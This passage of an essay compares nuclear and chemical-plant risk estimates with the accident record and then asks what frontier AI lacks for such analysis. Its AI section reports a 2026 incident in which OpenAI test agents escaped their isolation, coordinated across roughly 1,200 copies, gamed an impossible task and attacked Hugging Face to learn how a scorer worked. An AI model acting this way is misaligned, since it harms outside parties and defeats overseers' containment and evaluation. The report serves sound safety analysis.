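The operators turned off the water because they believed that the reactor had too much of it. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill up. Its level rose while the reactor was losing water, because water flowed up towards the stuck valve at the top of the tank and steam forming in the reactor pushed in still more.

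The operators should have inferred a leak from the falling pressure, but the level was high, and the two normally moved together. George Kunder, a supervisor who arrived at about 4:45, testified that he had never seen such a high level with such low pressure. Another clue was the temperature of the pipe below the relief valve, which reached 285°F (about 140°C), far above the 200°F that was supposed to indicate an open valve. But a valve had been leaking for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

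The plant's equipment performed fairly well in the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. At most 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system.

The design basis did much worse. According to the President's Commission, regulators and the industry had asked what the worst equipment failure could be, studied the break of a huge pipe very carefully, and assumed that a plant able to survive it would also survive lesser accidents. But a small leak gives people time to intervene and make things worse, whereas a large break develops so fast that the equipment has to respond by itself. Roger Mattson, an NRC official, testified that the agency had thought of the operator as "a force for good",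 so leaving him out of the analysis seemed cautious.

The single-failure rule reinforced this way of thinking. The President's Commission noted that licence applicants did not have to analyse what would happen if two systems failed independently. At Three Mile Island the relief valve stuck open, and closed valves kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The missing feedwater hardly affected the outcome, but it distracted the operators at a critical time. The licensing rules also did not treat the relief valve as "safety-related", so it was exempt from most quality checks.

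Engineers had a false idea of what to expect even from a large pipe break, the main accident Three Mile Island was designed to withstand. During licensing, the owner and the NRC had agreed that after such a break, a significant amount of hydrogen would take weeks to collect in the containment building. After the small leak that actually occurred, enough hydrogen to burn or explode collected within ten hours.

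### Warnings that did not reach the operators

The same sequence had begun 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened.

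Several people understood what it meant. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The President's Commission found that the memorandum "fell between the cracks". In January 1978 an NRC official noted that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, worked out the problem independently, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer his report. None of their warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

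Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, including one at Davis-Besse, and the company had not told its customers. One had stuck at Three Mile Island a year earlier. The owner responded by installing an indicator light, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, and it misled the operators during the accident. The plant's training department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. The NRC had a vast collection of operating reports but no systematic way to look for patterns in them.

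The President's Commission linked this inattention to the industry's clean record. After years of operation without any evidence of harm to the public, it wrote, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction". It thought this conviction helped explain why so many people had failed to take steps that could have prevented the accident. Four hundred reactor-years were far too few to justify the conviction, though they had already included nine stuck valves and an incident much like the accident.

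### Was the Reactor Safety Study right after all?

Three Mile Island restored the reputation of Rasmussen's study, WASH-1400. His team had named small leaks and operator error as major risks while regulators were concentrating on breaks in large pipes. The President's Commission criticised the NRC for making so little use of the study. It added that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in the more than 400 reactor-years of operation up to then. A Los Alamos analysis, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, also found the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that size.

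Industry analysts at the company Science Applications went further. Their report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. *WASH-1400*, the 1981 comparison with American, foreign and naval experience, also defended the study's error bounds, concluding that they were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. The Science Applications report was closer to the Lewis Committee on that point, since it found the error bounds too narrow by a factor of 13.

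These defences depend on which event one counts. By the study's figures, a stuck valve followed by a small release was fairly likely, but a core melt was not. Even at the top of the team's range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt within 400 reactor-years was only about 10 per cent. When the President's Commission reported, investigators thought that at most a few tons of fuel had become liquid, so it was reasonable to treat the accident as less than a core melt. That became much harder once engineers found how much of the core had melted. Still, a melt that had a 10 per cent chance of happening is not unlikely enough to refute the study.

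The team had foreseen the general kind of accident that occurred at Three Mile Island, but not the particular mistake that operators made. It had studied a Westinghouse reactor, while the one at Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox design with different steam generators. As Bartel notes, its analysis contained no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That seems generous, because the study mainly covered accidents that begin inside a plant at full power, and later analysts had to add much of the work on fires, floods, earthquakes and reactors in shutdown.

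### "One in 10,000 years"

Soviet officials gave similar numbers, but without a comparable study behind them. In February 1986 *Soviet Life*, a magazine the Soviet government published for American readers, ran an article on the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine. In it Vitali Sklyarov, the Ukrainian minister of power and electrification, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" and cited the plants' three safety systems. Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April.

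Sklyarov did not say whether he meant one reactor, one plant or the whole country, and the choice makes a large difference.

| If the figure refers to | Rate per reactor-year | Average gap between meltdowns among 400 similar reactors |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 25 years |
| The four reactors at Chernobyl | 1 in 40,000 | 100 years |
| A Soviet fleet of about 40 reactors | 1 in 400,000 | 1,000 years |

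The minister's figure is most naturally read as applying to each reactor, which makes him less optimistic than Rasmussen's team, whose estimate of the risk was half as high. The world had roughly 400 power reactors in 1986. If they were all as safe as he said, there would be a meltdown about every 25 years, and the chance of at least one in any given decade would be about 33 per cent. Most adults would live through a meltdown somewhere, even though the figure sounds as if it rules one out for thousands of years.

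No one could have checked the figure against experience either. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water flows through some 1,700 channels in a large block of graphite. The first full-size RBMK had started up only in 1973, and by April 1986 all of them together had run for fewer than 100 reactor-years. Even without a single accident, a record of that length can rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 33 per reactor-year.

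Soviet designers, like American ones, had thought hard about broken pipes. Boris Semenov, a Soviet official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in the agency's bulletin in 1983 that dividing the coolant among many separate channels made a serious loss of coolant practically impossible. The argument had some merit, because a break in one channel drains only a small part of the core. But the Chernobyl accident three years later began with a surge in the reactor's power, not a loss of coolant.

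### What Soviet engineers already knew

The RBMK had two dangerous properties. First, the chain reaction could speed up when water in the reactor's channels turned to steam, because the water had been absorbing neutrons and the graphite kept the reaction going without it. Second, each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, this graphite pushed out the water beneath it. For the first few seconds, a rod that was supposed to stop the reaction could strengthen it at the bottom of the core.

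This hardly mattered when enough rods were already partly inserted. On the night of the accident, the operators were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Grid controllers had delayed the test for hours, reactor power had fallen almost to nothing, and the operators had withdrawn most of the rods to raise it again. At 1:23:40 a.m. someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods began to move in, the power surged, and within seconds the reactor blew apart.

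Soviet specialists had seen each of these dangers before. In November 1975, the first unit of the Leningrad plant was returning to power after a shutdown when part of its core overheated, a channel burst and radioactive material escaped. In its 1992 report *INSAG-7*, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, found that the accident had led to very limited changes at most. It also found that operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the accident because the organisations running the plants did not exchange such information.

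Physicists discovered the effect of the rods in 1983, when they took measurements during the start-up of a new reactor at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The design organisation told the other RBMK plants about it and said that it would modify the rods. According to *INSAG-7*, it had not modified them by 1986, and the precautions it had recommended were missing from the plants' operating instructions. People in the industry apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

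A better-known warning was less relevant. In February 1979 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that builders of Chernobyl's second unit were departing from the design and that this could lead to accidents, so the leadership had reason to doubt the plant's quality seven years before the explosion. But the report was about construction work on a different unit from the one that exploded and contained nothing about steam or control rods, so correcting every fault it listed would not have prevented the accident.

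In August 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking the rules, and its safety advisory group largely accepted this in its first report. *INSAG-7*, the group's later report, put much more weight on the reactor's design, though it still criticised the operators for running the test in conditions that nobody had planned. It also found that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rules. The operators were required to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but the instructions did not explain that the shutdown system depended on this.

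The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had heard much of this in private at its meeting on 3 July 1986, more than two years after the designers learned about the control rods. Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, said that the physics of the reactor had determined the scale of the accident and that people had not known the reactor could run away in such a situation. Mikhail Gorbachev complained that scientists and ministers had told the leadership for 30 years that everything was safe.

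### Bad numbers, missing accidents and lost warnings

The evidence that engineers had the wrong accident probabilities is weaker than the two disasters suggest. The clearest numerical fault in the Reactor Safety Study was that its uncertainty range was too narrow. Critics had pointed this out before Three Mile Island, and some of the study's defenders conceded it afterwards. The Soviet figure was harder to defend. At Chernobyl, a delayed test and a few hours of awkward operation were enough to put the reactor in a state where its own shutdown system was dangerous, without any rare coincidence of equipment failures. Multiplying the failure rates of three safety systems would have given a very small probability, but that calculation would not have covered this kind of accident.

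More data on control rods would not have revealed this. In an ordinary event tree, the branch on which the shutdown system works leads to safety. In an RBMK with most of its rods withdrawn, that branch could lead to an explosion. An analyst who did not know about the graphite would have drawn the tree wrongly, and years of tests showing that the rods always moved on command would have made the analyst more confident in it.

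Whether an accident had been missed also depends on whom one means, because in both countries some specialists knew things that the operators did not. Rasmussen's team had included small leaks in its list of possible accidents, but the NRC paid them little attention, and the operators' training did not cover the combination of events they faced. The Soviet designers knew what the control rods could do, but the operators' instructions left it out.

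Hindsight makes such failures look simpler than they were. Investigators who know how an accident happened can search the files for the one memo that described it, but engineers beforehand had to pick that memo out from many others that came to nothing. Andropov's report seems prophetic but was not much use. The warnings from Davis-Besse and Ignalina were more useful because they identified the mechanism and the precautions were easy to take. Babcock & Wilcox needed to send its customers a clear instruction to keep the emergency pumps running. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an industry body whose tasks included spreading such lessons.

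Soviet engineers were well able to fix the RBMK, though it took more than a letter. After the explosion they modified the control rods at the remaining RBMKs, made them drop faster, required operators to keep many more rods in the core, and changed the fuel so that steam had less effect on the reaction.

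## Have the engineers' estimates matched the accidents that followed?

In 1986 there was too little operating experience to test a claim of one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for nearly 15,000 reactor-years, and researchers could compare calculated rates with actual accidents. Most who made the comparison did so because of the accident at Fukushima that year.

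### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down as designed, and emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water disabled all but one of the 13 generators. With almost no power to remove decay heat, the three cores overheated. In computer reconstructions that Siu and colleagues cite, core damage starts at about 4 hours in reactor 1, 42 hours in reactor 3 and 77 hours in reactor 2.

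*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 of the 13 would be about 1 in 100 billion. Engineers had known about common-cause failure for decades, and few would have assumed that the generators failed independently. Their mistake was to underestimate how high the waves could be. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) reports that waves of more than 10 metres had struck the area before. The evidence appeared only in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and neither the owner nor the regulator acted on it.

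### Counting core melts

Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. Three of the eight were at Fukushima, where Raju counts each reactor separately because each contributed its own years of operation to the total. But the same tsunami struck all three, so they are not independent evidence about how often accidents begin. Counting them as one accident gives a total of six, or about one every 2,500 reactor-years.

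*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts Fukushima as one accident and finds four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. Because there were so few accidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

Both counts are meant to cover core melts in power reactors, but they share only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju also counts two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting leave those out but include a 1967 accident at Chapelcross in Scotland. Researchers have to compile such lists themselves because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish a historical record of accidents.

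Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a broader list of ten core melts, some in experimental reactors. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events, with or without core damage, at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel factories, and measured each by its cost. They based their estimates on the events that cost at least $20 million.

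| Study | Events counted | Fukushima | Rate per reactor-year | Improvement over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 core-damage accidents at commercial reactors | Three accidents (one in a parallel analysis) | 1 in 1,900 (1 in 2,500) | Allowed for, not tested |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 core melts at power reactors | One | 1 in 3,700 | None in one set of incidents, modest in another |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 core melts, including experimental reactors | One | 1 in 1,500 | Significant |
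| Wheatley and colleagues | Events costing at least $20 million | One | 1 in 330 to 1 in 500 | Until 1986, then little or none |

The last rate is not comparable with the others because most of the events it includes did not damage a core. Among the three counts of core melts, the rate varies by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the list of accidents.

### Did the rate fall?

Dividing the number of accidents by reactor-years assumes that a 1960 reactor and a 2010 reactor are equally dangerous. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested this assumption by fitting several statistical models to the ten accidents in their data, with and without Fukushima.

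| Model | Estimated rate before Fukushima | Estimated rate after Fukushima | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8 per cent |
| Steady downward trend | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | More than threefold |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44-fold |

They prefer the third model because many of the same reactors run from one year to the next and safety improvements spread slowly. Their abstract calls the increase tenfold, but the model's figures put it at 44-fold. The model discards almost a fifth of the accumulated evidence each year, so after two decades without a core melt, a single accident outweighed nearly everything before it. The same ten accidents therefore support a current rate between 1 in 500 and 1 in 31,000, depending on how quickly a model discounts old evidence.

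The downward trend is statistically significant, but it partly reflects a change in the kinds of reactor listed. Five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, when the industry had accumulated only about 390 reactor-years. Three of those five were at experimental or demonstration reactors in the United States.

Raju's list is a fairer test because it contains only commercial reactors. Five of its six accidents happened in the first 5,061 reactor-years, up to the end of 1989. Fukushima was the only one in the next 10,186, so the rate fell from about 1 in 1,000 reactor-years to about 1 in 10,000. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of at least five of the six accidents falling in the first third of the record would be only about 2 per cent. This comparison favours the industry somewhat because the dividing line comes just after an accident, and the evidence of improvement is weaker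 if Fukushima counts as three accidents.

Studies of smaller incidents found less improvement. Rose and Sweeting analysed 16 incidents from a list in *The Guardian* and found no sign of learning. In a longer list, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the accident rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while operating experience grew more than 150-fold. These lists depend heavily on reporting. The United States had 54 of the accidents on Sovacool's list, but would have had about 15 at the rate recorded in other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors were less safe or the United States recorded accidents more fully. If reporting also became more complete over time, the lists would understate the improvement.

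Wheatley and colleagues measured accidents by cost and found a different pattern. Among events above their threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the few largest accidents became much more expensive. Fukushima alone accounted for about 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 events. In the 2015 paper, they estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) put that period at 65 to 150 years, with a standard error of about 50 per cent.

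### The regulator's reply

The NRC had to answer critics who said that the accident record discredited PRA. Siu and colleagues replied that worldwide accident counts wrongly treat whole plants as interchangeable. For example, one estimated accident rate of 1 in 500 per reactor-year came from counting Fukushima as three independent accidents and grouping together all boiling water reactors with either of two types of containment.

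Plants differ enough that a world average shouldn't be used to license a particular one, but those differences don't show that the calculated rates are right. Siu and colleagues also counted American reactors alone and found one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, which gives an average estimate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Recent PRA results for American plants average about 1 in 20,000, roughly five or six times lower.

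The table compares three calculated accident rates with the American record and Rose and Sweeting's worldwide count. For each rate, it shows the probability of at least as many accidents as actually happened, assuming that the rate is correct and accidents are independent. The third rate is the French company Areva's estimate for its new reactor, the EPR.

| Calculated rate per reactor-year | At least 1 accident in 3,840 American reactor-years | At least 4 accidents in 14,766 reactor-years worldwide |
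|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (American studies, mid-1990s) | 32% | 6% |
| 1 in 20,000 (recent American studies) | 17% | 0.7% |
| 7 in 10 million (Areva's estimate for the EPR) | 0.3% | about 1 in 2 billion |

The American record is compatible with the American estimates, though one accident in 3,840 reactor-years could hardly contradict them. The worldwide record shows that reactors in general have had accidents at a higher rate than 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. Even without Chernobyl, which defenders of PRA could exclude because nobody had calculated such a figure for its reactors, the chance of the other three accidents at that rate is only about 4 per cent.

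Wheatley and colleagues report that PRA specialists also argue that comparing many published figures with all accidents is unfair, because those figures cover only faults that start inside the plant. A core damage frequency that leaves out earthquakes and floods may be correct for internal faults, but it understates the total chance of core damage.

Raju mainly disputed the very low figures that manufacturers quote for new designs. He calculated that they have less than a one in a billion chance of being right, even if safety improves with experience. However, he assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early commercial plants. On that assumption, Areva's figure could be true only if the early plants had melted down less than once in 28,000 reactor-years, and the accidents plainly contradict that. The manufacturers claim more than a 50-fold improvement, so the assumption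 nearly rules out their claim in advance. They could not prove it from experience either, because by the rule of three that would take more than 4 million accident-free reactor-years.

### Estimates from near-accidents

The NRC also uses precursors to estimate how often core damage happens. The Lewis group had recommended using more operating data, and in the summer of 1979 the Accident Sequence Precursor programme began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its analysts add up the chances that each precursor would have led to core damage, and divide the total by the number of reactor-years in which the events occurred. Five events with a 1 in 50 chance each, in 100 reactor-years, would give an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, even if no core had been damaged.

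In the first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 event reports from American plants between 1969 and 1979 and found 169 precursors. According to the NRC, the resulting estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

Three events contributed most to the estimate: Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire, and a 1978 incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California, when a dropped light bulb short-circuited much of the control room's instrumentation. Because the estimate drew on Three Mile Island, it was not an independent check on the accident count. One core-damage accident in about 400 reactor-years implies a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

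The NRC (1983) acknowledged that the report was controversial because its estimate was so high, and the industry's operating institute assembled a team to review it. The next study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981 and found a lower average frequency, though not every decrease in the underlying failure rates was statistically significant. The programme was more valuable for its practical lessons. The Rancho Seco incident damaged no fuel, so it would not appear in a count of core melts, but engineers learned from it how one electrical fault could leave operators without reliable instruments.

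### Different analysts, different numbers

Since Fukushima, Japanese regulators have required plant owners to publish new PRAs every five years. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for 11 Japanese pressurised water reactors with those for American plants of the same generation. It covers only accidents that start inside the plant during normal operation, and excludes internal flooding where possible.

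The Japanese figures range from 0.75 to 4.3 in a million per reactor-year. Narukawa and colleagues put their average at about a tenth of the American average, but the individual figures they list imply about a seventh. Some of these older Japanese plants have lower estimates than some of the newest American designs.

Better equipment explains part of the difference. After Fukushima, Japanese owners added backup safety facilities, but an earlier assessment found that these cut the estimated frequency by only about half. Some Japanese plants switch automatically to recirculated cooling water, but so do some American ones. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases about ten times lower. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun the models with American data, so they could not say how much the lower failure rates matter, but they warn against reading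 the low figures as a direct measure of safety.

Apostolakis described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan, in which analysts expected estimates of about one in a million. By the end of 2011, Japanese reactors had run for about 1,560 reactor-years. If the rate for accidents of every kind had been one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of even one core melt in that time would have been about 1 in 640. Many current Japanese estimates are higher than those of 2004, despite added equipment, while American estimates have generally fallen since the 1990s.

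European researchers tested how the choice of analyst affects risk estimates for chemical plants by giving several teams the same plant. An early exercise used an ammonia store, and one participant's aims, as recorded in the EU research database CORDIS, included finding the origin and size of the uncertainties. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on a later exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams of regulators, consultants and researchers from different countries studied a site with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated ammonia tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks.

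The teams visited the site together, received the same documents and agreed on common assumptions, but their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen and how much harm each would do still differed greatly. Teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most important, even when their frequency estimates were far apart, but those that ranked accidents without considering probability could reach completely different conclusions.

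The differences came from the choice of failure database, the models of how gas escapes and spreads, national habits of analysis, and personal judgement. Lauridsen and colleagues note that even analysts using the same computer program often get significantly different results. They also describe a 1980s exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. The Lewis group had also criticised the Reactor Safety Study for giving error ranges that were too narrow.

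### When the plant changes

An analysis also assumes that the plant stays as the analysts described it. At Flixborough in England in 1974, staff removed a cracked reactor from a line of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which even a perfect study of the original plant would not have covered. They checked that the pipe could carry the flow but did not calculate the bending forces on it. Two months later the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people.

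In 1984, in Bhopal, India, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people. The refrigeration meant to cool the tank was switched off, the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and the flare meant to burn it was disconnected for repairs. An analyst who gave each of three such safeguards a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and multiplied those chances together, would estimate that only one release in a million gets past them, but every release gets past them when all three are out of service.

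### The size of the overconfidence

Ordinary PRA results were off by less than critics often suggest. Core damage has occurred once every 1,900 to 3,800 reactor-years, about 3 to 10 times as often as the average estimates for American reactors, which were once every 10,000 and once every 20,000. Part of the gap comes from old or foreign reactors that those averages didn't cover. Since 1990 the worldwide rate has been close to once every 10,000 reactor-years if Fukushima counts as one accident, though an estimate based on one accident is very uncertain.

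The lowest claims are much further from experience. Raju's observed rate is about 700 times Areva's figure for the EPR and about 5,000 times the figure that India's nuclear operator quoted for its Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. The new designs have too little operating experience to show their true rates, so these gaps are not measured errors. In aviation, Raju notes a prediction that was tested on the equipment it described. Boeing expected the batteries of its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the predicted rate.

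Engineers corrected many specific weaknesses, though often only after an accident had exposed them. Wheatley and colleagues cite a history of such changes written by Jukka Laaksonen of the Russian company Rusatom Overseas. After the chain reaction in an experimental reactor in Idaho went out of control, designers adopted the rule that a rise in power must tend to slow the reaction down. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control room simulators, new emergency procedures and risk models for individual plants. Fukushima led to designs that can remove decay heat for long periods without alternating current.

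Some corrections came from analysis alone. Siu and colleagues point out that PRAs had identified widespread loss of electrical power as an important risk long before Fukushima, and that plant owners made many changes in response to such studies. In the mid-1990s, American PRAs implied about a 1 in 10 chance of core damage somewhere in the country within ten years. By 2016 the figure had fallen to about 1 in 20, because both the plants and the models had improved.

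## What do AI systems lack that a reactor or chemical plant has?

Engineers' average estimates of core damage came fairly close to the accident record because analysts had more information than a count of past accidents. Developers of frontier AI have much less information for estimating risk.

| What engineers rely on | Power reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for parts | Measured for pumps, valves, relays and generators | None for the model itself |
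| A list of failure modes | Long, but incomplete | Open-ended |
| A limit on the worst outcome | The fuel in the core | The model's abilities, which grow with each generation |
| A stable design | Decades | Months |
| Tests that resemble service | A pump responds to a test as it would to an emergency | A model may recognise the test |

### Parts with failure rates

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network produces the desired output. Developers choose the layout and the training data, but nobody designs the individual numbers, and few of them have a function that an engineer could name or test separately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a power grid. Analysts can diagram how a grid's generators, transformers and breakers are connected, then combine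 their failure rates. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks cannot yet do this for AI.

An AI product also contains servers, cables and ordinary software, which do have failure rates. An analyst could use these rates to calculate how often the product stops working. But the failures that people fear most would happen while all of these parts were working normally.

Some analysts break down the harm instead of the model. They might divide a cyberattack into getting into a network, avoiding detection and doing damage, then estimate how much AI helps with each step. According to Jackson and colleagues, most such analyses treat the steps as independent, though a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The two machines in the invented plant weren't independent either, since a flooded basement could disable both, but an engineer could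 see that they were in the same room.

### A list of failure modes

A HAZOP team can ask what would cause "no flow" because the plant's drawings show where the flow should be. The team lists departures from a design specification, which most AI systems lack. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the country's nuclear regulator, explains that people use AI for tasks where they cannot write down the right output for every input. If they could, they could probably program the task without AI. Without a full description of correct behaviour, nobody can list all the ways a system might depart from it.

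A general-purpose model makes the list longer. Jackson and colleagues point out that its abilities are sources of risk rather than faults, since the harm depends on who uses them and how well the target is defended. A model that finds flaws in software is working properly whether its user is repairing the software or attacking it. Some failures are also hard to see, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

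Engineers' lists of the ways a reactor could fail were also incomplete, as the RBMK's control rods proved, but physicists with the right instruments could find the missing failure mode and describe it exactly.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents, which are copies of its models that carry out tasks by themselves, could attack software. According to OpenAI, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

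OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned work to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group.

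Many of the agents involved had been given a test task that was impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check.

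A careful analyst could have foreseen part of this. Developers already knew that models sometimes find unintended ways to score well, which they call reward hacking, so a list of failure modes for the test would probably have included cheating. But the list would have given the consequence as a wrong score. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting that hundreds of agents would attack another company to get around a check that did not exist. The Reactor Safety Study had similar trouble anticipating the accident at Three Mile Island.

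Any calculation that treated the agents as independent would also have failed to predict the incident. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company, about one would be expected to do so, and the chance of 700 doing so would be practically zero. But once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery became available to all the others.

OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack was at its height between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The company later acknowledged that some early signals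 could have led to a faster response.

The incident gives no failure rate for OpenAI's public products, because the models were running without the safeguards those products have, and some had far more time to reason than customers can buy. Wijk and colleagues also spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the team said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

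OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Part of the reason is that an AI agent is harder to contain than molten reactor fuel, which can break through concrete but cannot search for the weakest wall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "time-varying failure surface" to mean that an AI system can itself discover and exploit ways to fail that its developers did not know about.

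### A limit on the worst outcome

A reactor contains a known quantity of fuel, and a tank of ammonia cannot release more than it holds. This let engineers estimate the harm from an accident even when they had no idea how likely it was. The AEC's 1957 estimate of deaths was rough and depended on assumptions about weather and population, but it started from a measurable quantity.

Nobody has a similar starting point for AI. The catastrophes people worry about include a permanent loss of human control, and the harm from that has no natural maximum. Developers can copy a model as easily as any other file, and the number of copies running depends on how many computers are available.

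AI does have physical limits. A model needs chips and electricity, and it can affect the world only through the people and machines connected to it. It also cannot cause a disaster that requires an ability it lacks. If a model is plainly too weak to do much harm, that is a good argument for its safety even without an operating record. This argument resembles Weinberg's case for reactors with very low emissions.

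However, reactor designers intended to keep emissions low, while AI developers are working to remove their models' inabilities. Testers therefore have to measure again what each new model cannot do. Success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that has the ability may still fail because the testers asked in the wrong way or gave it too little time.

### A stable design

The NRC dropped most data from before 2006 when it updated its failure rates, because plants had changed too much. By the same standard, AI developers would have to drop nearly all their data every year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, after the incident, and by November the research group Epoch AI was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's newest model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

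Rapid replacement would matter less if engineers could calculate the effect of each change. The staff at Flixborough could have calculated the bending forces on their temporary pipe with existing methods, but they didn't. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how a modification will affect any but the simplest AI models. Developers correct an error by changing the training data or the learning method. Unlike repairing one valve, which does not change how the other valves behave, this can alter the model's response to every input, including those it handled correctly before.

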